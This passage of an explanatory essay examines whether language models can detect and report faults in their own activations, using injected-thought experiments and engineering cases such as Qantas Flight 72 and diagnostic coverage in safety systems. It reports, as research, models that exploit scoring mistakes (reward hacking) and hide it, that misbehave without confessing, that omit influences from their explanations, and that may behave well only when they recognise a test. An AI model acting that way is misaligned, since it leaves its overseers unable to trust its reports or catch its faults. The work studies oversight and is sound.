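whatever the question. If "Is the Earth flat?" starts at −10, the probability of yes rises from 0.005% to 0.09%, and nobody who counts answers will see a change. If the question about planted thoughts starts at −2, the probability rises from 12% to 73%. The same push looks like self-knowledge in one case and like nothing in the other.

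The post therefore compares the log-odds. Averaged over the 14 models, injection moved answers to the detection question no further towards yes than answers to factual questions, but individual models differed widely. Answers to the detection question moved 4.1 further in one small Qwen model and 2.8 less in a larger one. The proposed explanation is that injection weakens whatever preference a model started with, since it also moved several models away from obvious yes answers. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) found that a general shift explained the whole effect in Llama 3.1 8B. In the study by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, the planted concept hardly changed answers to plain factual questions, but it raised "yes" by up to 26 points on confusing ones such as whether snakes have eyelids.

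Lederman and Mahowald, in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used control questions that were much more similar to the real one. At many layers, Qwen3-235B was as likely to say that another model had received a thought as to say so of itself, so a yes at those layers is weak evidence that it detected a change in its own activations. At the more selective layers, it answered yes more often about itself. Even there, under one setting, the altered model said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16% of the time that someone was injecting thoughts into a cow. The rate for the real question was higher than either, so the bias toward yes does not explain the whole effect, but the effect is smaller than the raw detection rate suggests.

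Macar and colleagues offer different evidence against the idea that detection comes from a single direction that makes the model more likely to answer yes. If it did, moving the activations from concept A towards concept B might trigger detection, but the opposite move could not. Both moves triggered detection in 23% of pairs of readily detected concepts.

### Locating a change among ten positions

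The simplest way to avoid a bias towards answering yes is to avoid yes-or-no questions. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models a prompt with ten labelled tokens. They planted a concept in the activations at one of the ten tokens or at none, without changing the text, and the model had to give the label of the altered token or answer "none". The researchers took the permitted answer with the highest score at the first output token, so the model had none of its own output to read and they needed no second model to judge the answer.

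They repeated the test with six sets of labels (digits, letters and number words, each in order and shuffled). The first two columns of figures are averages over the six.

| Model | Correct position, altered prompts | Correct "none", clean prompts | Range of correct "none" across label sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% | 73–97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% | 13–97% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% | 50–100% |

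Guessing among the ten positions would give 10%, so all three models clearly used information about the change. The false alarms are still a problem, because Llama's depended on the answer labels, which have nothing to do with the state of the activations. Llama correctly answered "none" on 97% of clean prompts when the labels were letters in order, but on 13% when they were shuffled digits. Each figure comes from only 30 prompts, but the gap is far too large to be chance. The position scores are also inflated, because the researchers kept the 300 concepts that each model had located best in a preliminary round.

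Zou and colleagues traced the answers to attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. In each model they selected 32 gate heads in the middle layers, about 3% to 4% of all heads, that influence whether the model reports any position. One or two router heads in a later layer help to select which position. To test this division, they took the gate heads' outputs from a run with a concept at one token and the router heads' outputs from a run with a concept at another. The models named the token from the router heads' run in about 38% to 40% of trials and the token from the gate heads' run in 3% to 5%. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their clean values, the models mostly stopped reporting positions, even if the router heads still carried the location.

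The gate heads also help to explain why models locate some concepts better than others. In one measurement, the easily located concepts changed the heads' input signals by only 8% to 22% more than the other concepts did. But the heads were better aligned with those changes, so they responded more strongly. A model may therefore fail to report a change of a given size because the gate heads barely respond to changes in that direction.

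Locating a change to a model's activations may be easier than it sounds. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) added a vector to the activations for one of nine sentences, at four times the activations' normal size. They then trained a simple probe to identify the altered sentence from the activations at the end of the prompt. When OLMo 3 32B still had random weights, the probe was right 37% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Early in pretraining, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were still at chance. After pretraining, the model answered correctly 89.6% of the time, but only 37.7% when the vector was added a few layers later.

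A large planted vector thus leaves a trace that almost anything can detect, and a model that detects it need not be able to inspect subtler states. The result also need not conflict with pretrained Gemma's useless answers to the yes-or-no question, because the tasks differ. Rubin and colleagues asked which sentence was altered and did not offer "none" as an answer, so their model never had to decide whether any sentence had been altered.

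### Whether the model knows what was planted

Naming the concept in Lindsey's task may require no self-knowledge. Adding a bread vector to the model's activations makes the word "bread" more likely in any reply, so a model that has already said it detects a change may name the right concept just by writing the most likely word.

Lederman and Mahowald tested this explanation with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, 4% to 54% of Qwen3-235B's usable replies reported a detection, but only 1% to 14% named the right concept. Of the model's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". If the model had partial access to the concept, its wrong guesses should have been near misses, such as "cake" for "bread".

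They also found two interventions that affected naming more than detection. Putting the planted word in the conversation beforehand as a hint raised correct naming by up to 18 points and detection by up to 11. Removing the vector before the reply began barely changed detection, but it sharply reduced correct naming when the vector had been added to the later layers. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into a reply, while correct ones could take more than 40, which is consistent with the vector gradually shifting the text away from a default guess. In the terms used for machine diagnosis, these models detected a fault without isolating it.

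*Introspection or entropy?* supports the same conclusion. The researcher planted a concept in each model's activations, then asked about a thought of a particular concept, such as "oceans". None of the 14 models was significantly less likely to say yes when the planted concept was quite different, such as "masquerades", than when it matched the question.

There is some evidence that a model's reports reflect more than a push towards the planted word. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) describes running the test on six models that accept images as well as text. Gemma 3 27B viewed a plain grey image while a concept was planted in its activations. When asked for the first word that came to mind, it gave the planted concept 3.3% of the time. When asked about injected thoughts, with the same vector at the same strength, it detected and named the concept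 31.3% of the time. If the vector had only pushed the model towards the word, it should have affected both replies. Four of the other five models showed no such advantage, and the fifth could not be compared because it did not follow the instruction to give the first word that came to mind.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that their model's late layers distinguished several of nine planted concepts after the vector was removed. They distinguished "programming" almost every time but never "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that an after-effect of the vector could raise the concept's probability without the model having recognised anything. So far, the evidence that models can detect a change is considerably better than the evidence that they can identify what they detected.

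### Unusual prompts and unusual activations

Even when a model reports an "injected thought", it may be responding to something unusual rather than specifically to a change in its activations. Every altered run in Lindsey's design is also an unusual run, so a model that responds to anything odd will score as well as one that responds only to changes in its activations. To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept and that everything it wanted to say related to it.

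When the only choices were "injection" and "no injection", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often labelled these odd prompts as injections. Given a third choice, that someone had manipulated the text, Llama performed near chance and leaned towards reporting an injection, while Qwen mostly reported that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B, which had largely reproduced Lindsey's result in the simpler test, also failed the three-choice test.

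Images can cause a similar confusion. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues recorded only 3 false alarms from Gemma in 972 clean trials, which used both neutral images and pictures of objects. With a grey image, Gemma detected 44.7% of planted concepts. At those rates, if 1 run in 100 were altered, a report would be right about 59% of the time, far better than the 8% above. But a picture of an unrelated object cut detection to 15.3%. When the researchers reworded the instructions, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93% of pictures with nothing planted, such as "loyalty" for a picture of a dog. With stronger vectors, it often reported the planted concept as something visible in the image.

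Zou and colleagues argue that anomaly detection is a form of introspection, not an alternative to it, when the change arises inside the model and the report depends on that change, does not pass through text the model has written, and is more than a direct translation of the vector into words. Their fixed-text design supports this, because clean and altered prompts differed only in the activations. Singh and colleagues want stronger evidence, showing that a model represents its own states as states, and they accept that Lindsey never claimed that much.

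The experimental result matters even to someone who only needs an alarm, though that disagreement may not. Holding the text fixed shows that a signal can come from inside the model, but ordinary users' requests vary. If a strange request can trigger the same report as a change to the activations, the false-alarm rate depends on how often people make strange requests. Singh and colleagues think developers could probably train models to distinguish strange requests from changes to the activations.

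### Neurofeedback tasks

In neurofeedback, people see a running measurement of their brain activity and learn to change it. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to language models. They used a probe to turn a model's activations into labels, showed the model sentences with those labels, and asked it to label new sentences. The model did better than chance, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its activations.

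Singh and colleagues point out that the model could have worked out the labels from the sentences. If the probe separates moral from immoral actions, anyone who notices this can label the next sentence without access to the activations. They trained a new probe on randomly shuffled labels. This probe still defines a precise measurement of the activations, but it no longer matches any obvious meaning. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

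Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models could control their activations when told to imitate one of the labels. Here too, the model could succeed by writing a suitable sentence. Aoki and colleagues prevented this by making the model repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns while it tried to raise a score computed from its activations. They did not tell the model what the score measured. In the test of positive and negative tone, the measured positivity drifted upwards at the middle layer whether the score rewarded positivity, rewarded negativity or was random. Some comparisons across four models and three sets of sentences were statistically significant, but the effects were small and inconsistent. Failure on this task does not show that the models lacked information about the hidden state, because they had to change it and not just describe it.

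### What training adds

None of these models had been trained for the task, and training makes a large difference. Macar and colleagues used 400 concepts to train a single extra vector, which was added to one layer of Gemma on every run. On 100 concepts left out of the training, detection rose by 75 percentage points with no false alarms. They also describe experiments by Rivera and Africa, who fine-tuned models to detect up to 95.5% of planted vectors and name 71.2% of the concepts, again with no false alarms on concepts outside the training. That fine-tuning also made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

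Training can also produce reports that are accurate for the wrong reason. For example, a pump display that calculates flow from the motor speed will be right only until the pump's seal wears out. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to report individual internal values, such as the activation of one neuron, and found the same problem. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports closely followed the natural values on new text. But when the researchers replaced a value during a run, many of the reports did not follow the new value, and reports for late layers were often no better than chance. The models had learned to predict the value from other information that usually accompanies it.

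Their remedy was to replace the value at random during training as well, and to minimise

w × (error on natural values) + (1 − w) × (error on replaced values),

with w between 0 and 1 and a further penalty for changing the model's general behaviour. The reports then followed replaced values much better and remained accurate on natural ones. The advantage over ordinary fine-tuning was greatest on text unlike the training data. The skill carried over to new positions in the text but not to neurons or layers outside the training, so each additional neuron or layer needs data of its own.

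Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trains models to answer questions about internal states that arise in normal operation. For example, some models route each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts, and one question might be which expert in layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". In one of the models, a guess would be right about 1 time in 256, and the researcher can look up the true answer. Geiping reports that models can learn to answer such questions without losing other abilities. However, a correct answer does not by itself indicate whether anything is wrong with the model.

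### From planted changes to natural faults

A planted vector suddenly changes the activations of an otherwise normal model, whereas a defect from training, such as a false belief or a tendency to give in to users, is part of the weights and so present in every run. The circuit that Macar and colleagues describe responds when activations depart from their usual pattern. It may not respond to a habitual error, because the error is part of that model's usual pattern. This is an inference from how the circuit works, and none of these experiments tests it directly.

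Accidental damage, such as a corrupted number in memory, would be sudden, but there is no reason to expect it to resemble a concept. The closest tests of such damage use random vectors, and most of the results are discouraging. Lindsey had to use much larger random vectors than concept vectors to get any reports, and then got them in 9 of 100 trials. Gemma reported none of the 150 random vectors that Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues added at the strength that worked for concepts. Rubin and colleagues used random directions in half of their trials, and their results show that a model can locate such a change if it is large enough and the model is told in the prompt to expect it.

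A change to a model's activations can also affect its behaviour without appearing in its reports. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes planting a state that represents pain. The state changed the models' behaviour, and a probe could still read it at the point where the answer formed. However they were asked, untrained models reported the state no more often than in matched control runs, except in one case where the rate was 2.2 percentage points higher. After training, the models could name the state without error.

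Even a model trained on both natural and replaced values may handle them separately. Tang and colleagues found that the two kinds of value reached the report through overlapping but distinct sets of attention heads, and that some of the heads carrying replaced values became active mainly when there was a replacement to report. A model can therefore be accurate on replaced values and inaccurate on natural ones, which is why they test both. This is straightforward for a neuron's activation, because the true value is always available. To train or test reports of a natural fault, however, developers need runs in which they already know the fault is present, and they have no such runs for a fault that nobody has found.

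## Finding the faults that a system does not report

Nobody can write a test for a fault they have not imagined, but engineers can study how past faults escaped notice. A silent failure is a fault that produces no report, or a report that all is well. Such failures arise in a few recurring ways:

| Why no correct report arrives | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The fault changes no measurement | Feedback control hides a biased level sensor | Another sensor, or an active test |
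| No test covers the fault | A reading is wrong but within its permitted range | Planting a fault of that kind |
| The fault disables the test | A power cut stops both a pump and its alarm | A monitor with its own power supply |
| The reporting channel is faulty | A bad data link garbles the readings from a healthy part | Evidence that does not pass through the link |
| The report does not depend on the state | "I'm still alive" messages can continue during a deadlock like the Remote Agent's | Changing the state to see whether the report changes |

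A single accident can involve several of these.

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet suddenly pitched nose-down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau investigated for three years, and its report, *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011), attributes the accident to a fault in one of the aircraft's three air data units, combined with a design flaw in the flight computers that used its data.

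Each air data unit supplies the aircraft's speed, altitude and angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wings stall and lose lift, so the flight computers automatically push the nose down. Two minutes before the accident, unit 1 began to send brief false values, or spikes. The true angle of attack was about 2.3°, but some spikes gave 50.6°.

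The ATSB found that many of the spikes occurred when the unit's processor combined the value of one quantity with the label of another. Every value carries a status code that indicates whether it is valid. The unit marked almost all its inertial data (such as pitch and ground speed) as invalid, but sent the false angles of attack as valid.

### Why the unit's tests missed the fault

The manufacturer had estimated that the unit's built-in tests would detect 93.5% of all failures, and 98.5% of those in the processor module, where this fault almost certainly occurred. The tests did not cover this fault, and the ATSB found no evidence that any of them had malfunctioned.

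One test checked that each value was within its permitted range, but it ran before the processor attached the labels. Running it later would have caught few of the spikes, because most of them, including the false angles of attack, were within range. Another test sent a dummy pattern of ones and zeros to the output and read it back. This tested the transmitters and receivers, but not whether the processor had labelled the real data correctly. The unit also compared its angle of attack with those of the other two units, but only during takeoff.

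The unit had one more check that might have caught the spikes, but it would not have run because it relied on inertial data that the same fault had made invalid. In fast, level flight, this check compared the angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch, which should be almost the same. Even if it had run, it would only have sent a maintenance message that the crew would not have seen. The fault also stopped the unit from saving its fault messages properly, so investigators could not determine which tests had failed or when.

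The crew received a stream of warnings, most of them false, but no advice to turn off the air data part of unit 1, the only action that would have prevented the first pitch-down. When the same fault occurred on another of the airline's A330s that December, its crew had new instructions and turned that part off within 28 seconds.

### How two spikes got past the flight computers

Airbus had designed the flight computers to tolerate a faulty air data unit. For most quantities, the computers used the median of the three units' values, so one wrong value could not have much effect. For the angle of attack, they used the average of units 1 and 2. The sensors for units 2 and 3 are close together on the right side of the aircraft, and both can be wrong in the same way when the aircraft slips sideways. The median would then have been one of those two wrong values, even if unit 1 was correct.

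Two rules protected this average. If either value differed too much from the median of all three, the computers kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds. If a unit's value stayed wrong for more than one second, the computers ignored that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.

The flaw was in what happened when the 1.2 seconds ended. The computers then accepted the next values from units 1 and 2 without checking them against unit 3. This was usually safe, because a wrong value would by then have either returned to normal or lasted long enough for the computers to reject the unit. Airbus later reproduced the first pitch-down in simulations with two short spikes:

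| Time after the first spike began | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Value the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 to 1.2 seconds | Spike lasting less than a second | 2.3° | 2.3°, held from before |
| 1.2 seconds | 50.6°, from a second spike | 2.3° | 26°, the average |
| From about 1.6 seconds | 2.3° | 2.3° | Falls gradually from 26° |

At an angle of attack of 26°, the aircraft would have been close to stalling or already stalled, so the computers moved the elevators by 10° to push the nose down. The captain's control inputs had no effect for nearly two seconds. If the unit had failed more completely and sent a constant false value, the computers would have rejected that value after one second, and the failure would have done less harm.

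The flight computers also reported faults in themselves. Each has two channels that check each other's results. The channels read the air data at slightly different times, so they responded to the spikes differently, and each computer treated the disagreement as an internal fault. The crew therefore saw fault messages about computers that were working as designed.

Airbus engineers had written this part of the software in 1991 and 1992, after flight tests revealed a problem with an earlier version. In their safety assessment, they considered the possibility that a false angle of attack could push the nose down. But to work out how that could happen, they relied partly on the known ways an air data unit could fail, and the unit's manufacturer had not identified repeated spikes as one of them. The ATSB concluded that the engineers could probably have found the flaw by systematically examining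 how every type of input affected the software in each mode, especially when it switched between modes.

The same unit had also sent spikes for half an hour during a flight in September 2006, until the crew turned it off. Maintenance staff realigned the unit and ran a system test, but found nothing wrong because turning the power off and on had already cleared the fault. Extensive testing after the 2008 accident did not reproduce the fault either, and the ATSB could not determine what had triggered it.

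### Voyager 1's false telemetry

A healthy part can also appear faulty if something corrupts its reports. JPL's *Engineers Investigating NASA’s Voyager 1 Telemetry Data* (May 2022) described invalid readings from the system that keeps the probe's antenna pointed at Earth. Some looked random, and others did not match any state the system could be in. Yet the probe was still carrying out commands and returning science data, and its fault protection had not reacted.

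The best evidence that the antenna was pointing correctly was that its radio signal had not weakened. Antennas on Earth measured the signal's strength directly, so this evidence did not depend on the readings in question.

JPL's *Engineers Solve Data Glitch on NASA’s Voyager 1* (2022) reports that the pointing system had begun sending its data through an onboard computer that had stopped working years earlier, and which corrupted the data. Engineers fixed the problem by commanding the system to switch back to the right computer. They did not yet know why it had switched, but suspected a faulty command from another onboard computer. The false readings were therefore not reliable evidence of the pointing system's health, but they probably indicated a fault elsewhere.

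The team noticed the problem because the readings were impossible. If the dead computer had kept repeating the last good values, the telemetry would have looked normal, even if the antenna had later drifted off target.

### How much self-tests reduce the risk

Engineers who design industrial safety systems try to quantify the faults that self-tests miss. They follow IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety equipment, such as a system that closes a valve when the pressure gets too high. Such a system may sit idle for years, so a fault that would stop it from working, which the standard calls a dangerous failure, can remain hidden until the system is needed.

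Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the automatic self-tests detect:

coverage = rate of detected dangerous failures / rate of all dangerous failures.

The remaining dangerous failures stay hidden until technicians carry out a periodic test, known as a proof test, or until someone needs the system. On average, a hidden failure begins halfway between two proof tests, so it lasts for half the interval. This gives the approximation in HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's safety regulator:

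average chance of being failed when needed ≈ rate of undetected dangerous failures × test interval / 2.

The formula applies to systems needed no more than about once a year, so it would not suit an aircraft's angle-of-attack data, which the flight computers use continuously.

Suppose a shutdown system has one dangerous failure per million hours and technicians test it once a year, or every 8,760 hours. Without self-tests, the chance that it has failed when needed is 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.0044. If self-tests detect 90% of dangerous failures, only a tenth remain hidden and the chance falls to about 0.00044:

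| Diagnostic coverage | Average chance of being failed when needed | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0044 | 1 in 230 |
| 60% | 0.0018 | 1 in 570 |
| 80% | 0.00088 | 1 in 1,140 |
| 90% | 0.00044 | 1 in 2,280 |
| 99% | 0.000044 | 1 in 22,800 |

These figures leave out the time needed to repair the failures that self-tests detect. If each repair takes eight hours, this adds only about 0.000007 at 90% coverage, assuming that somebody acts on the report. SINTEF's *PDS Method Handbook* (2010), a Norwegian guide used mainly in the oil and gas industry, points out that some detected faults shut the plant down automatically, while others only raise an alarm that an operator has to respond to. If nobody repairs the fault after an alarm, it is as dangerous as one that was never detected.

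### Why the coverage figure is an assumption

When coverage is high, a small error in estimating it can change the risk a lot. If the true coverage is 80% instead of 90%, twice as many failures stay hidden and the risk doubles. An engineer who assumes 99% when the true figure is 90% underestimates the risk by a factor of ten.

Manufacturers usually calculate coverage from a list of failures. For the air data unit on Flight 72, the manufacturer's engineers divided each circuit module into small functional groups and listed the ways each component could fail. They took the failure rates from a standard handbook and used their own experience to estimate how often each type of failure occurred. Then they judged which failures the tests would detect, which gave the figure of 98.5% for the processor module. The spikes were not on the list, so they did not count as either detected or missed failures.

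Coverage also depends on the conditions of use. *Fault coverage* (2015), an entry in Electropedia, the international electrical vocabulary, defines a similar measure as the proportion of faults that can be detected "under given conditions". A buyer whose conditions differ from those in the manufacturer's analysis may get less protection.

SINTEF warns that manufacturers' predicted failure rates are often a tenth or less of the rates observed in operation. The possible reasons it lists include overestimating coverage and leaving out failures caused by errors in design, installation or maintenance. Operating records can correct some of these prediction errors, and the *PDS Data Handbook* (2021) revised its coverage values using more recent experience. But such records are least informative about rare faults and faults that nobody noticed.

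Even an accurate coverage figure does not measure how much harm the missed faults could do. Airbus had required fewer than 30 undetected failures per million hours in each half of an air data unit. The spikes occurred three times in 128 million hours of operation, or about 0.02 times per million hours, which was well within the target. One of those three occurrences injured more than 100 people.

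Proof tests do not find every hidden failure. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call the assumption that tests find them all "overly optimistic for many applications", because operators often cannot safely create the emergency that the system is meant to handle. SINTEF gives the example of a valve that closes during a test but is too weak to close against the high pressure of a real emergency.

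The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) shows how much imperfect testing can weaken protection, using the example of a shutdown system with three pressure sensors and two valves. The yearly valve test involves closing and timing the valves but not checking them for leaks. Leaks account for 15% of valve failures in the data used, so the test covers 85%. The system would reduce the risk by a factor of 717 with perfect tests, but the factor falls to 295 with realistic ones.

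The same correction applies to the simpler system with 90% diagnostic coverage. Suppose the yearly test finds 85% of the failures the self-tests miss, and the rest stay hidden until an overhaul every ten years. The chance that the system will be in a failed state when needed rises from 0.00044 to about 0.0010. Testing every six months reduces it only to about 0.0008, because most of the remaining risk comes from failures the test cannot find.

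### Explanations that leave out the cause

Nobody can calculate a similar coverage figure for a language model's explanations, because there is no list of everything that might influence an answer. Researchers can still test whether an explanation mentions one known influence. They add a cue to the prompt, such as "a professor thinks the answer is B", and check whether the answer changes. If it does, a complete explanation should mention the cue.

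Early tests showed that models often failed to mention what had influenced their answers. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues biased models towards certain answers, for instance by making option A correct in every example the models saw. The models' explanations almost never mentioned the bias. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. When a hint had affected the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

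Karvonen and colleagues ran similar tests in August 2026. In one, a user asked for a judgement on a personal dispute described on Reddit and added an opinion about who was in the wrong. The other used exam questions with a hint about the answer. The researchers asked two Qwen models to explain their answers. They also trained both models to explain their behaviour, using the results of thousands of experiments on those models. The table shows how often the explanations attributed the answer to the opinion or hint when it had changed the answer and when it had not.

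| Model | Opinion, answer changed | Opinion, answer not changed | Exam hint, answer changed | Exam hint, answer not changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1% | 1% | 9% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 84% | 82% | 59% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0% | 0% | 38% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained | 61% | 31% | 70% | 29% |

Before training, both models failed to report nearly every case in which the user's opinion had changed their answer. After training, the small model blamed this cue far more often, but it did so equally often whether or not the cue had changed its answer, so its explanations were no more informative. The larger model learned to distinguish the two cases to some extent. But on exam questions, it still blamed the cue in 29% of the cases where the cue had made no difference. If a cue changed only 1 answer in 10, about four in five of the model's reports that it had been influenced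 would be wrong.

An outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, did not solve the problem. Given the same conversations, it attributed every answer to the user's opinion, whether or not the opinion had affected it. On the exam questions, it identified about 90% of the cases in which the hint had changed the answer, but it also wrongly attributed the answer to the hint in roughly 40% of the others.

### Changing the prompt to find the cause

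Planted cues test only influences that researchers already have in mind. Karvonen and colleagues also looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary use, mainly in replies to real users' prompts. For each prompt, they sampled 30 responses from a model, and a second model flagged anything odd. An agent then edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measured how often the behaviour occurred after each edit. A complete investigation cost about $1 to $2.

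In one case, a short function in an animation script multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by its first parameter, rounds down and adds its second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma 3 27B gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses when the parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". With "upper" and "lower", the error rate was still about 57%.

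The error persisted when the researchers removed the rest of the script, so the surrounding code did not cause it. It still occurred 73% of the time when a comment correctly explained what the two parameters did. The names had evidently misled the model, even though it had traced each step of the calculation correctly.

In another case, a user gave Qwen3-8B a list of 14 television shows and asked for a story about two of them. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its written reasoning cited the show's popularity. The show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. The show's popularity had not changed, so it could not explain the difference.

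Reasoning can also leave out an influence without giving a false reason. When asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator, Qwen3-8B instead described the peace-seeking Wilson of real history in 29 of 30 responses. In 27 of them, its reasoning did not mention how it would portray Wilson, so a reader checking it for errors would have found nothing to explain the change. When the researchers replaced Wilson's name with an invented one, the peace-seeking description appeared in only 3 of 30 responses.

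Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether a model's explanation helps someone else predict its behaviour. They gave five other models a conversation and asked whether a particular edit would change the result. Explanations from the untrained Qwen models did not improve these predictions. Explanations from the trained models helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they confidently named specific causes that were often wrong.

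Giving Claude Opus 4.8 access to three tools that describe a model's activations did not help either, as none of the three tools improved its predictions. The descriptions often mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected the two. The cause was explicit in one tool's descriptions for only 0.6% of the edits that had changed the behaviour.

The models did better when they only had to answer yes or no. Karvonen and colleagues trained them on the question "would this edit change your answer?", then tested them on the planted cues, which were not part of the training. Before training, the small model said yes nearly every time. Afterwards, it said yes in 82% of the cases where the user's opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it had not. The larger model almost never gave a false yes, but it missed 89% of the cases where the opinion had mattered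 and 55% of those where the exam hint had, so a "no" from it was weak evidence that the cue had no effect.

### Training models to admit misconduct

A model that cheats on a task, for example by exploiting a mistake in how its work is scored, may learn to hide this if admitting it would lower its reward. Some researchers therefore train models to admit such behaviour. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), Turpin, Arditi and colleagues first trained a model to mention cues that had influenced it. They then rewarded it for following misleading cues, which encouraged it to cheat. The model mentioned the cue's influence 94% of the time, compared with 10% for a model that had skipped the first stage of training.

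OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025) describes training a model to write a separate report, after finishing a task, on whether it followed its instructions. The reward for this report depends only on its honesty, and admitting a fault does not reduce the reward for the answer. In tests designed to provoke misconduct, a version of GPT-5 Thinking misbehaved without admitting it in 4.4% of cases on average.

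That 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong, so the miss rate depends on how often the model misbehaved. If it misbehaved in 20% of cases, it would have failed to admit 22% of its misconduct, and its confessions would be fairly reliable. If it misbehaved in only 5%, it would have failed to admit 88%, and they would be nearly useless.

This training has two further limits. A model can't report breaking a rule if it doesn't recognise that it broke one. And during training, someone has to judge whether each confession is honest, which is hardest for misconduct that people can't detect any other way.

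Success with planted hints may not carry over to ordinary use. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment by Hase and Potts in which a method for making written reasoning more faithful improved results by 35 percentage points with planted hints, but by only 2 points on more general questions.

### What planted faults, changed inputs and outside checks can find

Planting faults is the most direct way to measure a miss rate, because the tester knows how many faults there are. A clean result proves little without many trials, as with the Remote Agent's deadlock-free runs on the ground. An engineer needs about 300 planted faults without a miss to be 95% confident that a self-test detects at least 99% of such faults. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of fault in the test. Before Flight 72, testers could have planted thousands of constant errors and single spikes in the angle-of-attack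 data without exposing the flaw, which took a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first to trigger.

Changing the input can show whether a report depends on what it is supposed to describe. A technician can apply a known pressure to a sensor and check whether the display shows it. If a status light stays green after someone disconnects the part it monitors, a green light is not a reliable sign that the part works. A researcher can test a language model by removing the supposed cause of its answer from the prompt and sampling new answers to see whether they change.

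This method can miss a cause when either of two causes would be enough to produce the behaviour. If a user's opinion and a hint in an attached document would each lead a model to the same answer, removing only one won't change that answer. Small influences are also hard to detect. In 30 responses, a rise from 10% to 15% is only one or two extra cases, and Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as having an effect only if it changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points. Some suspected causes also can't be removed on their own. For example, if researchers suspect that a model behaved well because it recognised a test, they can't remove that recognition without changing much else in the prompt.

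Periodic outside checks can reveal lasting faults without anyone guessing the cause. Technicians can run a shutdown system from sensor to valve, and developers can give a language model a fixed set of tasks with known answers after every update. These checks find only faults that are present during the check and affect its result. They can miss faults that come and go, like the one in the air data unit, and faults that appear only under real conditions, like a valve too weak to close against full pressure. A language model can likewise pass every task in a fixed set and fail on requests outside the set.

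## Deciding when an outside monitor is needed

A self-test usually depends on some of the parts it checks, so a single fault can disable both a part and its test. On Qantas Flight 72, the fault that caused an air data unit to send false readings also invalidated the inputs to the unit's own check, which might have caught them. An outside monitor helps only if the same fault doesn't disable it too. The monitor can also have faults of its own, so when it disagrees with the system, someone has to work out which is wrong.

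### How many units it takes to find a faulty one

*On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (Preparata, Metze and Chien, 1967) treats this mathematically, using a system of units, such as processors, that test one another. Every test ends in a pass or a fail. A healthy unit always gives the correct result, but a faulty unit can give either result, whatever the condition of the unit it tests.

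Under these rules, a unit that fails its own test must be faulty, because a healthy unit would have passed. But a unit that passes could be healthy or faulty. Two units that test each other do little better. If each reports the other as faulty, at least one of them is, but the results don't show which.

Preparata and colleagues proved that identifying up to t faulty units from one round of tests requires a total of

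n ≥ 2t + 1

units, and that at least t others must test each unit. To see why 2t units are too few, divide them into two groups of t. Suppose every unit passes the members of its own group and fails the members of the other. Either group could be the faulty one, so nobody can tell which to replace. The requirement for t testers has a similar explanation. If fewer than t units test a particular unit, all of its testers could be faulty, and no reliable result would show whether that unit is faulty too.

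For one faulty unit, t = 1, so three units are enough if each has one tester. Let A test B, B test C and C test A:

| Faulty unit | A's test of B | B's test of C | C's test of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| A | Either | Pass | Fail |
| B | Fail | Either | Pass |
| C | Pass | Fail | Either |

No set of results fits two rows, so an engineer can always identify the faulty unit as long as no more than one is faulty. If A and B are both faulty, the results could be pass, fail, fail, and the engineer would wrongly identify C, the only healthy unit, as the faulty one.

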